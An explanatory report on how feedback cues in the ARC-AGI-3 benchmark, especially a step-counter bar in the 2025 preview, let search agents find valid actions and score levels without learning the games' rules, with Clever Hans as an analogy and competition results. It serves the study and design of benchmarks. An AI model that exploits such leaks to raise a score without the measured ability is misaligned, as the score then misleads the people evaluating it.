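# How Feedback Signals in Interactive Benchmarks Reveal Task Structure: Timing Bars and Other Cues

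## What an interactive benchmark tells its solver

An interactive benchmark tests a solver inside an environment, usually a small game. The solver, which may be a search program, a trained network, a language model or a person, observes the environment, chooses an action, receives a reply and chooses again. It isn't told the rules and must work them out from the replies alone. These replies sometimes contain more information than the designers intended. In the 2025 preview of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for instance, a bar showing the number of steps remaining moved only when an action was valid. A program could use the bar to identify valid actions and complete levels without learning what the game was about.

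A static benchmark, such as a set of exam questions, does not have this problem in the same form. The solver sees the whole question and gives one answer, which a marker compares with a key. The designers can read everything the solver will see. In an interactive benchmark, the solver's choices decide what it sees next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) divides those choices into exploration, which probes the rules, and execution, which carries out a plan. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) reports that the preview competition's time limits allowed up to 96,000 actions in a single game. Each action brought a reply, so even very small hints could add up.

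Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, write the loop as

(aₜ, Wₜ₊₁) = Think(Wₜ, Tₜ)

Here Tₜ is everything the solver has seen and done before its action at step t, Wₜ is its current model of the world, aₜ is the action it picks, and Wₜ₊₁ is the revised model. In this scheme, the model is a list of mechanisms, each with a condition and an effect. In the game BP35, one mechanism is that pressing left moves the player one cell left if that cell is clear. Another is that pressing left against a solid block doesn't change the player's horizontal position. The scheme also covers a much poorer solver, whose W is only a table of which actions made something happen.

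### The ARC-AGI-3 format

ARC-AGI-3 is the running example here because its designers documented it closely and its preview contained an unusually clear case of the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds and runs the benchmark, describes a turn-based format. At each turn the solver receives a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, or several frames in a row if something on the screen is moving. It answers with one action. The possible actions are five keys, an undo, and a click on any of the 4,096 cells, and each game uses some of these. Nothing changes between turns, so a solver can think for as long as it likes.

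The number of possible actions varies from game to game. Rudakov and colleagues counted four in the preview games that use arrow keys, 4,096 in those that use clicks, and 4,100 in those that use both. A solver can find out which of four keys work in four presses, but testing every cell would take 4,096 clicks, so knowing which cells respond is much more useful.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. In ls20, as Rudakov and colleagues describe it, the first level requires the player to change the shape of a key to open an exit. The second adds pellets that refill the player's supply of steps, and the third adds colour to the key. The 25 public games contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), and the Foundation holds back two more sets of 55 games for scoring.

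The designers tried to keep hints out. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the Foundation publishes only a four-character code for each game, since a proper name might suggest the goal. In its standard prompt, the Foundation tells a language model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to send an action. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a reply still includes the state of the game, the progress across levels and the available actions along with the grids. The solver has to discover what the objects are, what the inputs do to them and what completes a level.

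The Foundation wants a score to reflect four abilities:

- exploration, which is getting information by acting;
- modelling, which is turning observations into an account that predicts what will happen next;
- goal-setting, which is deciding what to aim for when nobody has said;
- planning and execution, which is finding a route to that goal and correcting it on the way.

When the full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules, which is the kind of play the designers wanted to reward, although a high score alone does not show that a solver played that way.

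### Valid actions, no-ops and leaks

A feedback signal is anything the environment returns after an action, including the picture, messages, metadata, the score and the time taken to reply. By this definition, ARC-AGI-3 gives far more feedback than level completion, which Rudakov and colleagues call its only feedback signal. Their description is right if feedback means information about success.

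A valid action is one that the game's rules accept in the current state, whether or not it has a visible effect. A no-op is an action that leaves the game state unchanged, apart from any step counter. Every invalid action is a no-op, but some no-ops are valid. If a player presses left against a wall and the game accepts the key and counts a step, the press is both valid and a no-op. If the game ignores the key, the press is invalid. When the Foundation maps a game's states, it records invalid actions as transitions that change nothing.

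A validity signal is any feature of the reply that is more likely, or less likely, after a valid action than after an invalid one. It does not have to be perfectly reliable. Some validity signals are deliberate. ARC Prize's documentation explains that every reply lists the available types of action, which tells the solver which keys work. If clicking is available, the list does not show which of the 4,096 cells respond.

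A leak is a feedback signal that lets a solver score without the ability the designers want to measure. The environment alone determines whether something is a validity signal, but whether it is a leak also depends on the purpose of the test. The same signal would be harmless in a benchmark designed to measure how fast a program finds the buttons.

A signal can also mislead. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), a member of the Tufa Labs team, which competes on ARC-AGI-3, said that agents often mistake running down the energy bar for the goal. The energy bar, also called the step counter, appears in the same frame as the game, so a newcomer has to work out that it is not part of the puzzle.

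These definitions suggest a working test for whether a signal is a leak. A solver that does not model the rules, such as a program that only tracks which actions had an effect, plays with the signal in place and with it removed or scrambled. A group of people new to the game plays under the same two conditions, with new people or new games for the second. S and S₀ are the solver's scores with and without the signal, and H and H₀ are the people's. If S − S₀ is large while H − H₀ is close to zero, the signal is a leak, and S − S₀ roughly measures its size.

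If both scores fall, people needed the signal to understand the game, and removing it has produced a different and harder game. If neither falls, perhaps nobody was using the signal, or something else in the reply may carry the same information. For example, a program without the step counter may do just as well by checking whether the rest of the picture changed.

Scrambling leaves the signal visible but breaks its connection with validity, for example by making the bar move at random. It is a useful addition to removal, because removing part of the picture can disrupt a program for reasons unrelated to leaks. Scrambling also allows a more specific prediction, because a solver that depends on the signal should make the particular mistakes that the false signal points to.

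### Clever Hans

Both halves of this test are more than a century old. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolmaster in Berlin, exhibited a horse named Hans that appeared to add, read and keep track of the calendar, answering with taps of a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse, when shown a number on a card, tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when Pfungst repeated the trials with the sum known.

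The horse, Hans, was evidently getting information from the questioner. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and found that he answered 2 of 35 questions (6%) correctly when the questioner was out of sight and 89% of 56 when the questioner was in view. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not account for the difference.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had worked less well. Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight. On Pfungst's figures, that would have made Hans right slightly more than half the time with his view supposedly blocked. An experimenter who only partly removes a signal can wrongly conclude that the solver never needed it.

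The signal was a head movement. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and at the correct tap they jerked their heads up by a barely visible amount. They didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results. Pfungst did not need a human comparison group, because anyone who can add 3 and 4 will answer seven regardless of how the questioner's head moves.

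Hans never knew which tap would be the last. After each tap, he got only a cue to continue or stop. A validity signal provides equally little information. After each action, the solver learns whether it counted, but not why.

Experimenters have kept making this mistake. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many animal studies still pass peer review without proper controls for such cues. A review of David Wilson's book *The Welfare of Performing Animals* criticizes Wilson for leaving out that Hans taught himself to read these signals, which people find very hard to do. The review argues that this was clever, and it was, although Hans was not doing arithmetic.

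### Is a validity signal a fair cue?

Much the same defence applies to a program that watches for changes on the screen, and it is a good defence because noticing when nothing happens is part of learning a game. A person who presses a key and sees no effect rules it out and tries another. This is a form of exploration, the first of the four abilities that the Foundation wants to measure.

The think-aloud study by Liu and colleagues supports this. They recorded 64 people talking through their play on the 25 public games, and found that people explored unfamiliar situations without any concrete hypothesis more often than language models did. Players understood a mechanism before it first operated in only 57 of 1,425 cases, so people, too, mostly learn from the game's feedback.

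ARC Prize itself has treated some of this information as something players should be given. After the preview, it reported that too many users were unsure which actions were valid, and it decided to show the available ones explicitly. If a solver can fairly read this kind of fact in the metadata, it would be odd to call it unfair to infer it from a bar.

All of this seems correct, but it doesn't establish that validity signals are harmless, because it concerns only the first thing a solver does with them. The people in the study did more. One player of the game TU93 worked out that an enemy was following the player's own path, and planned to lead it on a detour. The study covers only successful play, so we can't tell from it how often people get no further than finding the keys that work. Some programs also go further. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026)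 describes an agent that tests hypotheses in short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules, so a click with no effect is one piece of evidence among many. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition.

The program that Rudakov and colleagues built for the preview has no representation of the goal or the rules. It keeps a map of the frames it has seen and the actions it has tried in each, and it seeks out actions it has not tried. With 4,000 actions per game, it completed 19 levels across the six preview games, against 9 for a program that acted at random. In full eight-hour runs, it completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels. Feedback is not the only reason for these results, since the program also splits the picture into objects and clicks on the likelier ones first, and it ignores the step counter.

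Dries Smit's agent won the preview competition by searching among actions that changed the frame. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Smit guessed that this approach was not at all what François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, would want from a good solution. He said he had built the agent to get the highest score he could in two weeks.

*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that non-intelligent strategies can reach all 25 public games of the full benchmark, ten of them in a single blind step. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own random baseline, which scored zero on the same games, so "reach" is very unlikely to mean "win".

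A signal can therefore be both a fair cue and a leak. It is fair if an honest player would naturally use it. The leak is more serious the further a solver can get without learning anything else. The Foundation already accepts that random play will sometimes complete a tutorial level, so a validity signal that gets a rule-blind program through the tutorial and no further does little damage to the score. If the signal also gets the program through the later levels, where success should depend on combining everything learned so far, the score no longer measures what the designers intended, even if people notice the signal too.

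## How the timing bar revealed valid actions

The timing bar in the 2025 preview was inconspicuous. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) describes single purple cells in the top few rows of the frame that disappear as the player uses up steps. When none remain, the level restarts. Sawtell-Rickson was coding solutions by hand and wanted a function to read the number of steps left. The function was simple, but writing it required knowing that the purple cells stood for steps and would stay in the same place, neither of which a newcomer knows. ChatGPT, describing a frame of the maze game ls20, guessed that the row of dots might be a progress bar, a health bar or decoration.

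A solver did not need to know any of this to notice whether the bar had moved.

### Smit's account of the preview

The evidence that the bar revealed valid actions comes mainly from Dries Smit, whose agent StochasticGoose won the preview competition. On Machine Learning Street Talk in July 2026, Smit recalled that when an action did nothing in the game, nothing on the screen changed, "not even the timer bar". The agent could therefore treat a motionless bar as a sign that the action had failed and rate it lower for that frame.

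This account comes from one participant, Smit, who gave it on a podcast almost a year after the competition. In its August 2025 review of the preview, ARC Prize conceded that some of the games were "too friendly to random search", which is consistent with Smit's account, but didn't mention how the bar behaved.

The way Smit built the agent provides better support. According to the notes published with its code, Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the agent learned from pairs of frames and actions, each labeled by whether the frame had changed. The notes describe the input as the full 64 by 64 frame and don't mention masking the bar. If the bar had moved after every action, every label would have been "changed" and the agent would have had nothing to learn. It did learn, so some actions must have left the whole frame unchanged, including the bar, unless the code masked the bar in a step the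 notes omit.

Other entrants also relied on recognising actions that did nothing. In *ARC AGI 3 Preview Competition*, Abhiraj describes playing at random and analysing only the frames in which something had happened. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, discarded actions that left the state unchanged. This is weaker evidence for Smit's description, because both entrants could have recognised those actions from the rest of the picture. The description is very likely right for the games that StochasticGoose played well, but it is less certain that all six preview games worked this way.

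### One turn, step by step

The sample click game in ARC Prize's *Actions* documentation shows the order of events within a turn. It belongs to the later public toolkit and has no timing bar, so it can't settle how the preview games treated a rejected click, but it does show where the question arises. The player has to remove coloured shapes by clicking on them, and each turn runs as follows:

1. The click arrives as two coordinates, each from 0 to 63.
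2. The game converts the coordinates to a position on its own grid, which may be coarser than the picture. The first level of the sample has an 8 by 8 grid, so a block of 64 neighbouring cells in the frame counts as one position.
3. The game looks for a shape at that position. If it finds one, it removes the shape and checks whether the player has won. If it finds nothing, it leaves the game state alone.
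4. The game completes the turn in either case and returns a frame.

A designer who adds a step counter has to decide where in this sequence the game deducts a step. If the game deducts a step only when it finds a shape, the bar will move on a hit and stay still on a miss. If it deducts a step just before it completes the turn, the bar will move every time. The two versions may differ only in the position of a single line of code. A designer could easily choose the first out of kindness, since deducting a step for a click that missed everything can seem unfair.

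The table below assumes that the bar counts accepted actions only. "Board" means everything in the frame except the bar.

| What the rules do with the action | Board | Bar | What the bar adds to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject it | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rules out an accepted action with a hidden effect |
| Accept it, with a visible effect | Changes | Loses a step | Nothing about validity, since the change already shows it |
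| Accept it, with no visible effect on the board | Stays the same | Loses a step | The only sign that the action counted |

The bar is most useful when an accepted action has a hidden effect. Suppose a door opens on the third press of a switch, and the first two presses don't change the board. A solver that watches only the board will probably give up on the switch after one press, but one that also watches the bar can see that the press counted and has a reason to try again. Rudakov and colleagues note that the player sees only part of the board by the eighth level of ls20, so an accepted action there could also change something out of view.

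Smit's wording leaves it unclear whether the bar moved after a valid no-op, such as walking into a wall. He spoke of actions that did nothing in the game, which seems to include such no-ops. He also said that in the redesigned games the bar moves even when a valid action changes nothing, which implies that in the preview it did not. If so, the preview bar moved only when an action changed the game, not whenever the game accepted one, and the bottom row of the table applies only when an action altered something hidden. The distinction hardly matters to a solver looking for clickable cells, because a click on empty background is neither accepted nor able to change anything.

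In practice the bar may have added little. Rudakov and colleagues' program masked it and still completed more than half of the preview levels, so visible changes on the board must have been enough for many levels. Masking also turns frames that differ only in the number of steps left into one state on the program's map, and they report that this greatly reduced the number of states it had to track. Some agents for the full benchmark also set the status display aside. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes one that excludes the display when comparing its predictions with the real grid.

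This suggests that the preview bar was useful mainly because it didn't obscure whether an action had worked, and less because of the information it added. The bar stayed still when an action failed, so a program could check for success by comparing two whole frames, without knowing that the bar existed. If the bar had moved every time, every pair of frames would have differed, and the program would first have had to find the bar and mask it.

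### Wrong guesses that cost no steps

If rejected actions don't move the bar, they also don't bring the level closer to a restart. A solver can then click repeatedly on empty background without using up any steps. This report calls that free probing.

A click that missed used no steps, but it still took time and counted towards the solver's total number of actions. However, according to Rudakov and colleagues, the competition ranked solvers by levels completed and used the action total only to break ties. It allowed ten actions a second, so a thousand misses would take less than two minutes of an eight-hour run.

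A replay that ARC Prize describes is consistent with this. In the click game vc33, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks that had no result, then learned what it could click on and began to use it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a person needs fewer than five actions to finish the first level of vc33. A level that short hardly needs a budget of 350 steps, so if every failed click had used a step, the level would probably have restarted several times before the agent found anything. ARC Prize mentions no restarts, but its description is only a caption and might have left them out.

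The replay also gives a rough idea of how few cells respond. If the agent was clicking roughly at random at this stage, a wait of 350 clicks is the average for a screen with about a dozen live cells. One run can't establish the number, but it suggests that the example in the next part, with 36 live cells, is not extreme.

### What the signal saves in a click game

Suppose a level has four buttons, each three cells by three. The buttons cover 36 live cells, and the other 4,060 cells in the frame do nothing. To complete the level, the player must press the buttons in one exact five-press sequence. Any other five presses restart the level.

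A solver that knows which cells are live but not what the puzzle is about might press buttons at random. Each attempt takes five presses, and there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, so the solver would need 1,024 attempts on average, or 5,120 clicks. If it kept a list and never repeated a sequence, it would need about half as many.

A solver that doesn't know which cells are live has to click anywhere in the frame. On average, it makes 4,096/36 ≈ 114 clicks for each one that lands on a button. It needs the same 5,120 presses, so its expected total is about 583,000 clicks.

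Within the preview's limit of 96,000 actions per game, the solver that clicks anywhere would have only about a 15% chance of completing this one level, while the solver that knows the live cells could complete 18 such levels on average. Abhiraj also found that random play explores click-based games poorly.

The ratio between the two totals does not depend on the puzzle. Let n be the number of cells and k the number of live ones. When rejected clicks are free, they change neither the board nor the number of steps left, so removing them from the record leaves exactly the game that the better-informed solver would have played. If that game takes N presses on average, then

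expected clicks, clicking anywhere = N × n/k

expected clicks, live cells only = N

and knowing the live cells saves a factor of n/k. A harder puzzle increases N for both solvers and leaves the ratio at 114.

This reasoning fails when a rejected click uses up a step, because misses then shorten the attempt. In the harshest version, the level restarts after any five clicks, including misses. A solver that clicks anywhere must then hit the right button on all five clicks. Each click has a 9/4,096 chance of doing so, and the chance that all five succeed is about 1 in 20 trillion. Knowing the live cells now reduces the expected number of clicks by a factor of (n/k)⁵, or about 19 billion, instead of n/k.

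A real game would allow some slack. Suppose instead that the level restarts after five presses or 100 clicks, whichever comes first. The random clicker will then make five presses in only about one attempt in 500, and only one in 1,024 of those attempts will have them in the right order.

| Expected clicks to complete the level | Misses are free | Restart after 100 clicks | Restart after 5 clicks |
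|---|---|---|---|
| Solver that clicks live cells only | 5,120 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Solver that clicks anywhere | 583,000 | 52 million | 98 trillion |

The top row is constant because a solver that never misses is never penalized. Penalizing misses therefore makes it much more useful to know which cells are live. It also makes this harder to learn, but still possible, because the solver keeps its memory when a restart resets the level.

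Knowing the live cells doesn't reveal the order of the presses. The better-informed solver would need 24,576 clicks on average for a sequence of six presses. For seven it would need 114,688, which is over the preview limit. So in a level this strict, a solver that knows only which actions count can get through just the short sequences.

Actual levels are often easier, since a player may reach the goal by many routes. ARC Prize's results list 255,964 actions and 18 completed levels for StochasticGoose, or roughly 14,000 actions per completed level, including actions on levels it never finished. This is far more than any person would need, but the preview's rules allowed it.

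### How much one click reveals

The better-informed solver in the example already knew the live cells. A real solver has to find them, and a single random click reveals very little.

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a random click in the example, the chance of a yes is p = 36/4,096, or about 0.9%, and the average information in the reply is

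H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.07 bits

A yes gives the solver about 6.8 bits of information, but fewer than one in a hundred clicks gets a yes. The usual answer is no, which gives only about 0.01 bits because the solver could have predicted it.

There are about 2²⁹⁴ ways to choose 36 cells from 4,096, so a solver that treats the cells as unrelated needs about 294 bits to find the 36 live ones. At 0.07 bits a click, that takes about 4,000 clicks. The solver can't do much better than trying every cell, because nothing it learns about one cell helps it with the next.

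The solver does much better if it assumes that neighbouring cells behave alike. If it knows that every button is at least three cells wide and three high, it can click on every third cell of every third row. This can't miss a button and takes 441 clicks, less than a tenth of the 5,120 that the level itself requires.

Clicks that miss a button don't use a step. Only four of the survey's 441 clicks will land on a button, so the survey uses four of the level's five steps. If every click used a step, the survey would take about 88 times the level's budget.

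A solver that can see shapes may need even fewer clicks. Suppose the frame contains 12 separate shapes, four of which are buttons. The solver can click each shape once, and the first reply carries about 0.9 bits, roughly 13 times as much as the reply to a random click. The feedback signal is the same in both cases, but the solver now uses it to learn whether a shape is a button instead of whether a random point is on one.

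Rudakov and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of generalising. With 4,000 actions per game, their random program completed three levels across the three public preview games. When they made it choose among single-coloured shapes instead of single cells, it completed five levels of vc33 and two of ft09, another click game. This version had no map of past states and didn't use the bar to decide where to click. Any program that can divide a picture into objects can therefore get some of the saving in actions that one might credit to a validity signal.

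A solver also has to generalise from one frame to the next. The released preview games were deterministic, so a click that failed once would fail again in the same state. But each accepted action shortens the bar, which makes the frame new even if the board looks the same. A solver that stores results by exact frame would have none for the new frame and would have to start again. It needs either to mask the bar or to learn a general rule about what is clickable. StochasticGoose did the latter by training a neural network.

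### Why the signal saves little in ls20

The maze game ls20 uses only the four arrow keys. In a corridor, where two of the four directions are blocked, n/k is 4/2, so a solver that tries only the open directions needs half as many key presses as one that picks keys at random. At a dead end, where only one direction is open, it needs a quarter as many. These reductions are small compared with the factor of 114 in the click game.

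Each reply in the corridor carries a full bit, more than a reply to a random click, because yes and no are equally likely. But with only four keys, there is little to find out. Even if blocked moves used up steps and the budget had no spare steps, the saving for a five-move route along a corridor would be 2⁵ = 32, compared with 19 billion for the five presses in the click game.

ls20 is difficult because the player must decide where to go and what to do to the key on the way. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a random player a chance of exactly 1 in 355 of completing the first level in the full benchmark, where the player has three lives. Rudakov and colleagues' program completed two levels in 4,000 actions, but from the third level on, there were too many possible states for it to explore. A perfect list of valid moves would not have helped much, because the program would still have had to explore the states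 those moves led to.

More capable agents can have the opposite problem in this game. On Machine Learning Street Talk, the Tufa Labs team described agents that understood what the maze required and brought the player to the exit with everything correctly matched, but stopped one move short. The last cell looked like it was outside the maze, so the agents assumed they couldn't move there. The team said a person would just try the move.

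## Agents that search by predicting change

The three programs that completed the most levels in the 2025 preview competition all chose actions that were likely to change the picture, and none tried to work out a game's rules. StochasticGoose, the winner, trained a neural network to predict these changes. Blind Squirrel, which came second, and Rudakov and colleagues' program, which came third, recorded them on a state graph, a map of the states they had already seen.

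### How StochasticGoose chose an action

Each frame is a grid of colour codes from 0 to 15. The codes are labels with no numerical meaning, so StochasticGoose splits the frame into 16 layers, one for each colour. In each layer, a cell holds 1 if it has that colour and 0 if it doesn't.

These layers feed a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across a picture and does the same calculation at every position. Tufa Labs lists four layers of filters, growing from 32 channels to 256, followed by two outputs. One estimates, for each of five keys, the probability that pressing it will change the frame, and the other estimates that probability for a click on each of the 4,096 cells.

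The click output is also convolutional, so what the network learns about a red square in one corner applies to red squares everywhere else. One successful click can therefore raise the estimates for other similar buttons. A network that flattened the picture into one long list of numbers would have to learn about each cell more or less separately.

Each training label y is 1 if the action changed the frame and 0 if it didn't. If the network had predicted a change with probability p, its error on that example is

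L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Suppose the network gives a click a 1% chance of working, and it works. The error is 4.6, compared with 0.01 if the click had failed. The correction to the network's output is proportional to |y − p|, so the surprising success produces a correction 99 times as large as an expected failure would. A small extra term in the training keeps the predictions from becoming too lopsided, so the agent continues to try actions it rates poorly.

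Tufa Labs and ARC Prize both call this reinforcement learning, a term that usually refers to learning which actions lead to reward over time. Here each label concerns a single action, and the network never learns that one change leads to a better state than another. The method is closer to ordinary supervised learning, with the game supplying the labels.

The agent keeps up to 200,000 examples and discards duplicates. The preview games were deterministic, so a duplicate would add no information. Repeating a rejected click produced an exact duplicate because even the bar stayed still.

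StochasticGoose first draws a type of action and then, if the type is a click, draws a cell. Both draws are random but weighted by the network's estimates, so the agent favours promising actions without always choosing the top one. If it instead drew evenly from all 4,100 options in a game that combines four arrow keys with clicks, it would press an arrow key only about once in a thousand actions.

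When StochasticGoose reaches a new level, it empties its store of examples and starts again with an untrained network. This avoids misleading the network with labels from a level that worked differently, but the network must also relearn what a button looks like.

### Why Smit gave up on modelling the game

Smit considered several more ambitious designs. He said on Machine Learning Street Talk that ordinary reinforcement learning made little sense because the only reward was for completing a level, and an agent never returns to a level it has completed. Training a network in advance was also unattractive because the network would have overfit to the only three public games. Smit said that before the final test he was not close to the top of the leaderboard, where it was very easy to overfit.

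Smit then tried curiosity. The agent would train a world model, a network that predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action. It would then explore wherever the predictions were poor, because those are the parts of the game it has yet to learn. Smit found this promising but couldn't get it working in the two weeks he had, so he settled for assuming that any change in the frame is interesting.

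Tufa Labs sponsors the programme, as MLST discloses in its notes, but Smit did little to promote the agent on it. Later work also makes his choice look sensible. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) trained world models on the public games of the full benchmark. They found that copying the previous frame predicts 98.8% of cells correctly, so a model can appear very accurate without having learned any rules. They therefore scored only the cells that a rule had changed.

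On this measure, a network that had first trained on recordings of people playing other games averaged 53% accuracy over roughly the first ten occurrences of a rule, compared with 16% for the same network without that training. With three public games to learn from, Smit was much closer to having no such training. He also needed the agent to start acting usefully within about 1,000 of the 100,000 actions the time limit allowed. Predicting one yes or no is far easier to learn in that time than predicting the colours of 4,096 cells.

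StochasticGoose's drawback is that it values all changes equally. In the maze game ls20, a step back to the cell the player just left counts as much as a step into a new one. All four arrow keys move the player in open space, so even a perfect predictor would give each a probability of 1, and the agent would wander at random. After n random moves in open space, a player is typically about √n cells from where it started, so getting 20 cells away takes around 400 moves.

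### The run on vc33

Predicting change works much better in vc33, a game in which the player clicks to adjust the volumes of objects until their levels match certain heights. ARC Prize reported that StochasticGoose began this game with nearly 350 fruitless clicks.

Those clicks were all labeled 0, so the network could learn to lower its estimates for the kinds of background it had tried. When a click finally worked, the large error would have sharply raised the estimates for that button and for anything that looked like it. The agent could then use most of its actions on live buttons, pressing them until the heights happened to match.

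But a program can find the buttons with far fewer clicks. Rudakov and colleagues' program had no training and tried clicking on distinct shapes before anything else. In five runs, it completed the first level of vc33 in a median of nine actions, and never needed more than 24. Starting with the reasonable assumption that distinct shapes are worth clicking first would therefore have made most of the 350 clicks unnecessary.

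### Searching a map of states

Blind Squirrel and the program by Rudakov and colleagues dealt with the wandering problem by recording the states they had visited. Each built a state graph from frames, with actions as the links between states. An action that changes nothing links a state to itself, so there is no reason to repeat it from that state.

Will Dick's Blind Squirrel also removed actions that led in loops. It must have ignored the bar in some way to detect them, because a player who walks in a circle returns to the same place with fewer steps left, so the bar changes and the full frame no longer matches. Removing actions that appear to do nothing is risky in games with hidden effects, such as a door that opens only on the third press of a switch.

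Blind Squirrel did have something like a goal. Each time it completed a level, it labelled the states in its map with their distances from completion. It then retrained a small image-recognition network to rank state-action pairs by how close they seemed to the next success. This let it prefer one change over another, but only after it had completed a level by searching. Even then, the network had very few successes to learn from. Onoda and colleagues point out that an agent leaving the first level has a single example of success, and must separate the condition that completed the level from everything else on the screen.

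Rudakov and colleagues used no learning at all. On each turn, their program does the following:

1. It divides the frame into connected patches of a single colour, which become its possible click targets.
2. It masks the patches that look like a status bar and computes a short code from the rest of the frame. If the code is already on the map, the program treats the state as one it has visited.
3. It sorts the click targets into five tiers by size, shape and how much their colour stands out. Probable buttons come first and probable status bars last.
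4. If the current state has untested actions in the tiers opened so far, it picks one of them at random.
5. If there are none, it follows the shortest known route to a state that does have one.
6. If no such state is reachable, it opens the next tier and looks again.

In a deterministic game with everything visible, this procedure will eventually try every likely action in every state it can reach. But it can't apply what it learns in one state to another. If a screen has 12 patches and only four respond to clicks, the program may waste eight clicks finding that out, and then another eight in the next state. StochasticGoose would learn from the first eight failures but could then keep returning to the same states.

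An error in the program affected its official result. If an action made the level restart, the program didn't mark the action as tested. When that action was also the nearest untested one to the starting position, the program kept returning to it and restarting the level. The official run completed 12 private levels. In five later runs without the error, the median was 16, which would have been enough for second place.

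### What each part of the explorer contributed

Rudakov and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered by starting with random play and adding the parts one at a time, with a limit of 4,000 actions per game. Random play completed six levels of the three private games. Choosing among patches instead of cells raised the total slightly by making one level of lp85 possible. Preferring untested actions, without a map for returning to them, made the program slightly worse at as66, where it completed four levels. The full method completed seven levels of as66, two of lp85 and one of sp80.

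On the three public games, the full method completed five levels of vc33, two of ft09 and two of ls20. Random play that clicked on patches did equally well in vc33 and ft09, so within 4,000 actions the map added no levels in these two click games, where knowing what to click was apparently most of the problem. The map did help in ls20, which has only four keys and where the difficulty is getting somewhere new.

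With the full eight hours, the program completed a median of 16 private levels and 14 public ones. The allowance had grown from 4,000 actions per game to as many as 96,000, but the total rose only from 19 levels to 30. The gains depended heavily on the game. The program completed all nine levels of as66 in every run, while in ls20 it was still stuck after the second level. It completed the sixth level of vc33 in four of the five runs, but needed a median of about 69,000 actions.

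The number of states, which stopped the program in ls20, can grow very quickly. If a board has 16 two-colour tiles and each click flips one tile, it has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible states, and a program without a goal may have to visit a large share of them. A board with 25 tiles has over 33 million. A person who notices that the tiles should match a pattern needs at most one click per tile.

The same study compared these results with Fluxonian, an agent built on the language model GPT-4.1 that played by writing code. Fluxonian completed five private levels with about 4,000 actions per game. Rudakov and colleagues conclude that it did worse than random play, which completed six. The evidence is weak because the difference is only one level, and they compare one official run of Fluxonian with the median of five random runs. The comparison also counts only completed levels, and Fluxonian's result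 is very different when efficiency is included.

### The results under two rankings

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* ranked entries by levels completed, but the organisers also published a score comparing each agent's actions with people's. They received 12 submissions and tested eight on the three private games.

The efficiency score gives an agent credit for each level it completes, based on how many actions it took compared with people. If people take 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent gets 10% of the credit for that level. It gets no credit for levels it doesn't complete. ARC Prize averages the credit within each game and then across games.

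Tomas Engine, one of the lesser entries, was a language-model agent that often crashed. It completed one level and scored 3.70%. According to Rudakov and colleagues' results, the private games had eight, eight and nine levels. Full credit for one level of the nine-level game would be worth 1/9 of that game and 1/27 of the total, or 3.70%. The match strongly suggests that all levels in a game had equal weight and that Tomas Engine played its one level about as efficiently as a person.

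The last column below estimates how efficiently the other agents played the levels they completed. It is each score multiplied by 25, the number of private levels, and divided by the number of levels the agent completed. The figures are approximate because the games differed slightly in length.

| Agent | Levels completed | Total actions | Score | Average credit per completed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
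| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% | 17% |
| Blind Squirrel | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% | 13% |
| Rudakov and colleagues | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% | 8% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% | 5% |
| Fluxonian | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% | 40% |
| Play Zero Agent | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% | 22% |

StochasticGoose comes first on both measures, but the order below it changes considerably. Ranked by efficiency, Fluxonian would have come second, ahead of Blind Squirrel, despite completing eight fewer levels. Rudakov and colleagues' program would have fallen from third to sixth, behind Tomas Engine, which completed only one level.

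The efficiency score counts only actions on levels that the agent completes, so it differs from dividing levels by total actions. StochasticGoose used more total actions per completed level than Blind Squirrel, roughly 14,000 against 8,400, but earned more credit per level. Presumably it spent many of those actions on levels where it was stuck. StochasticGoose's 17% is also an average, so a few easy levels completed quickly might account for much of it.

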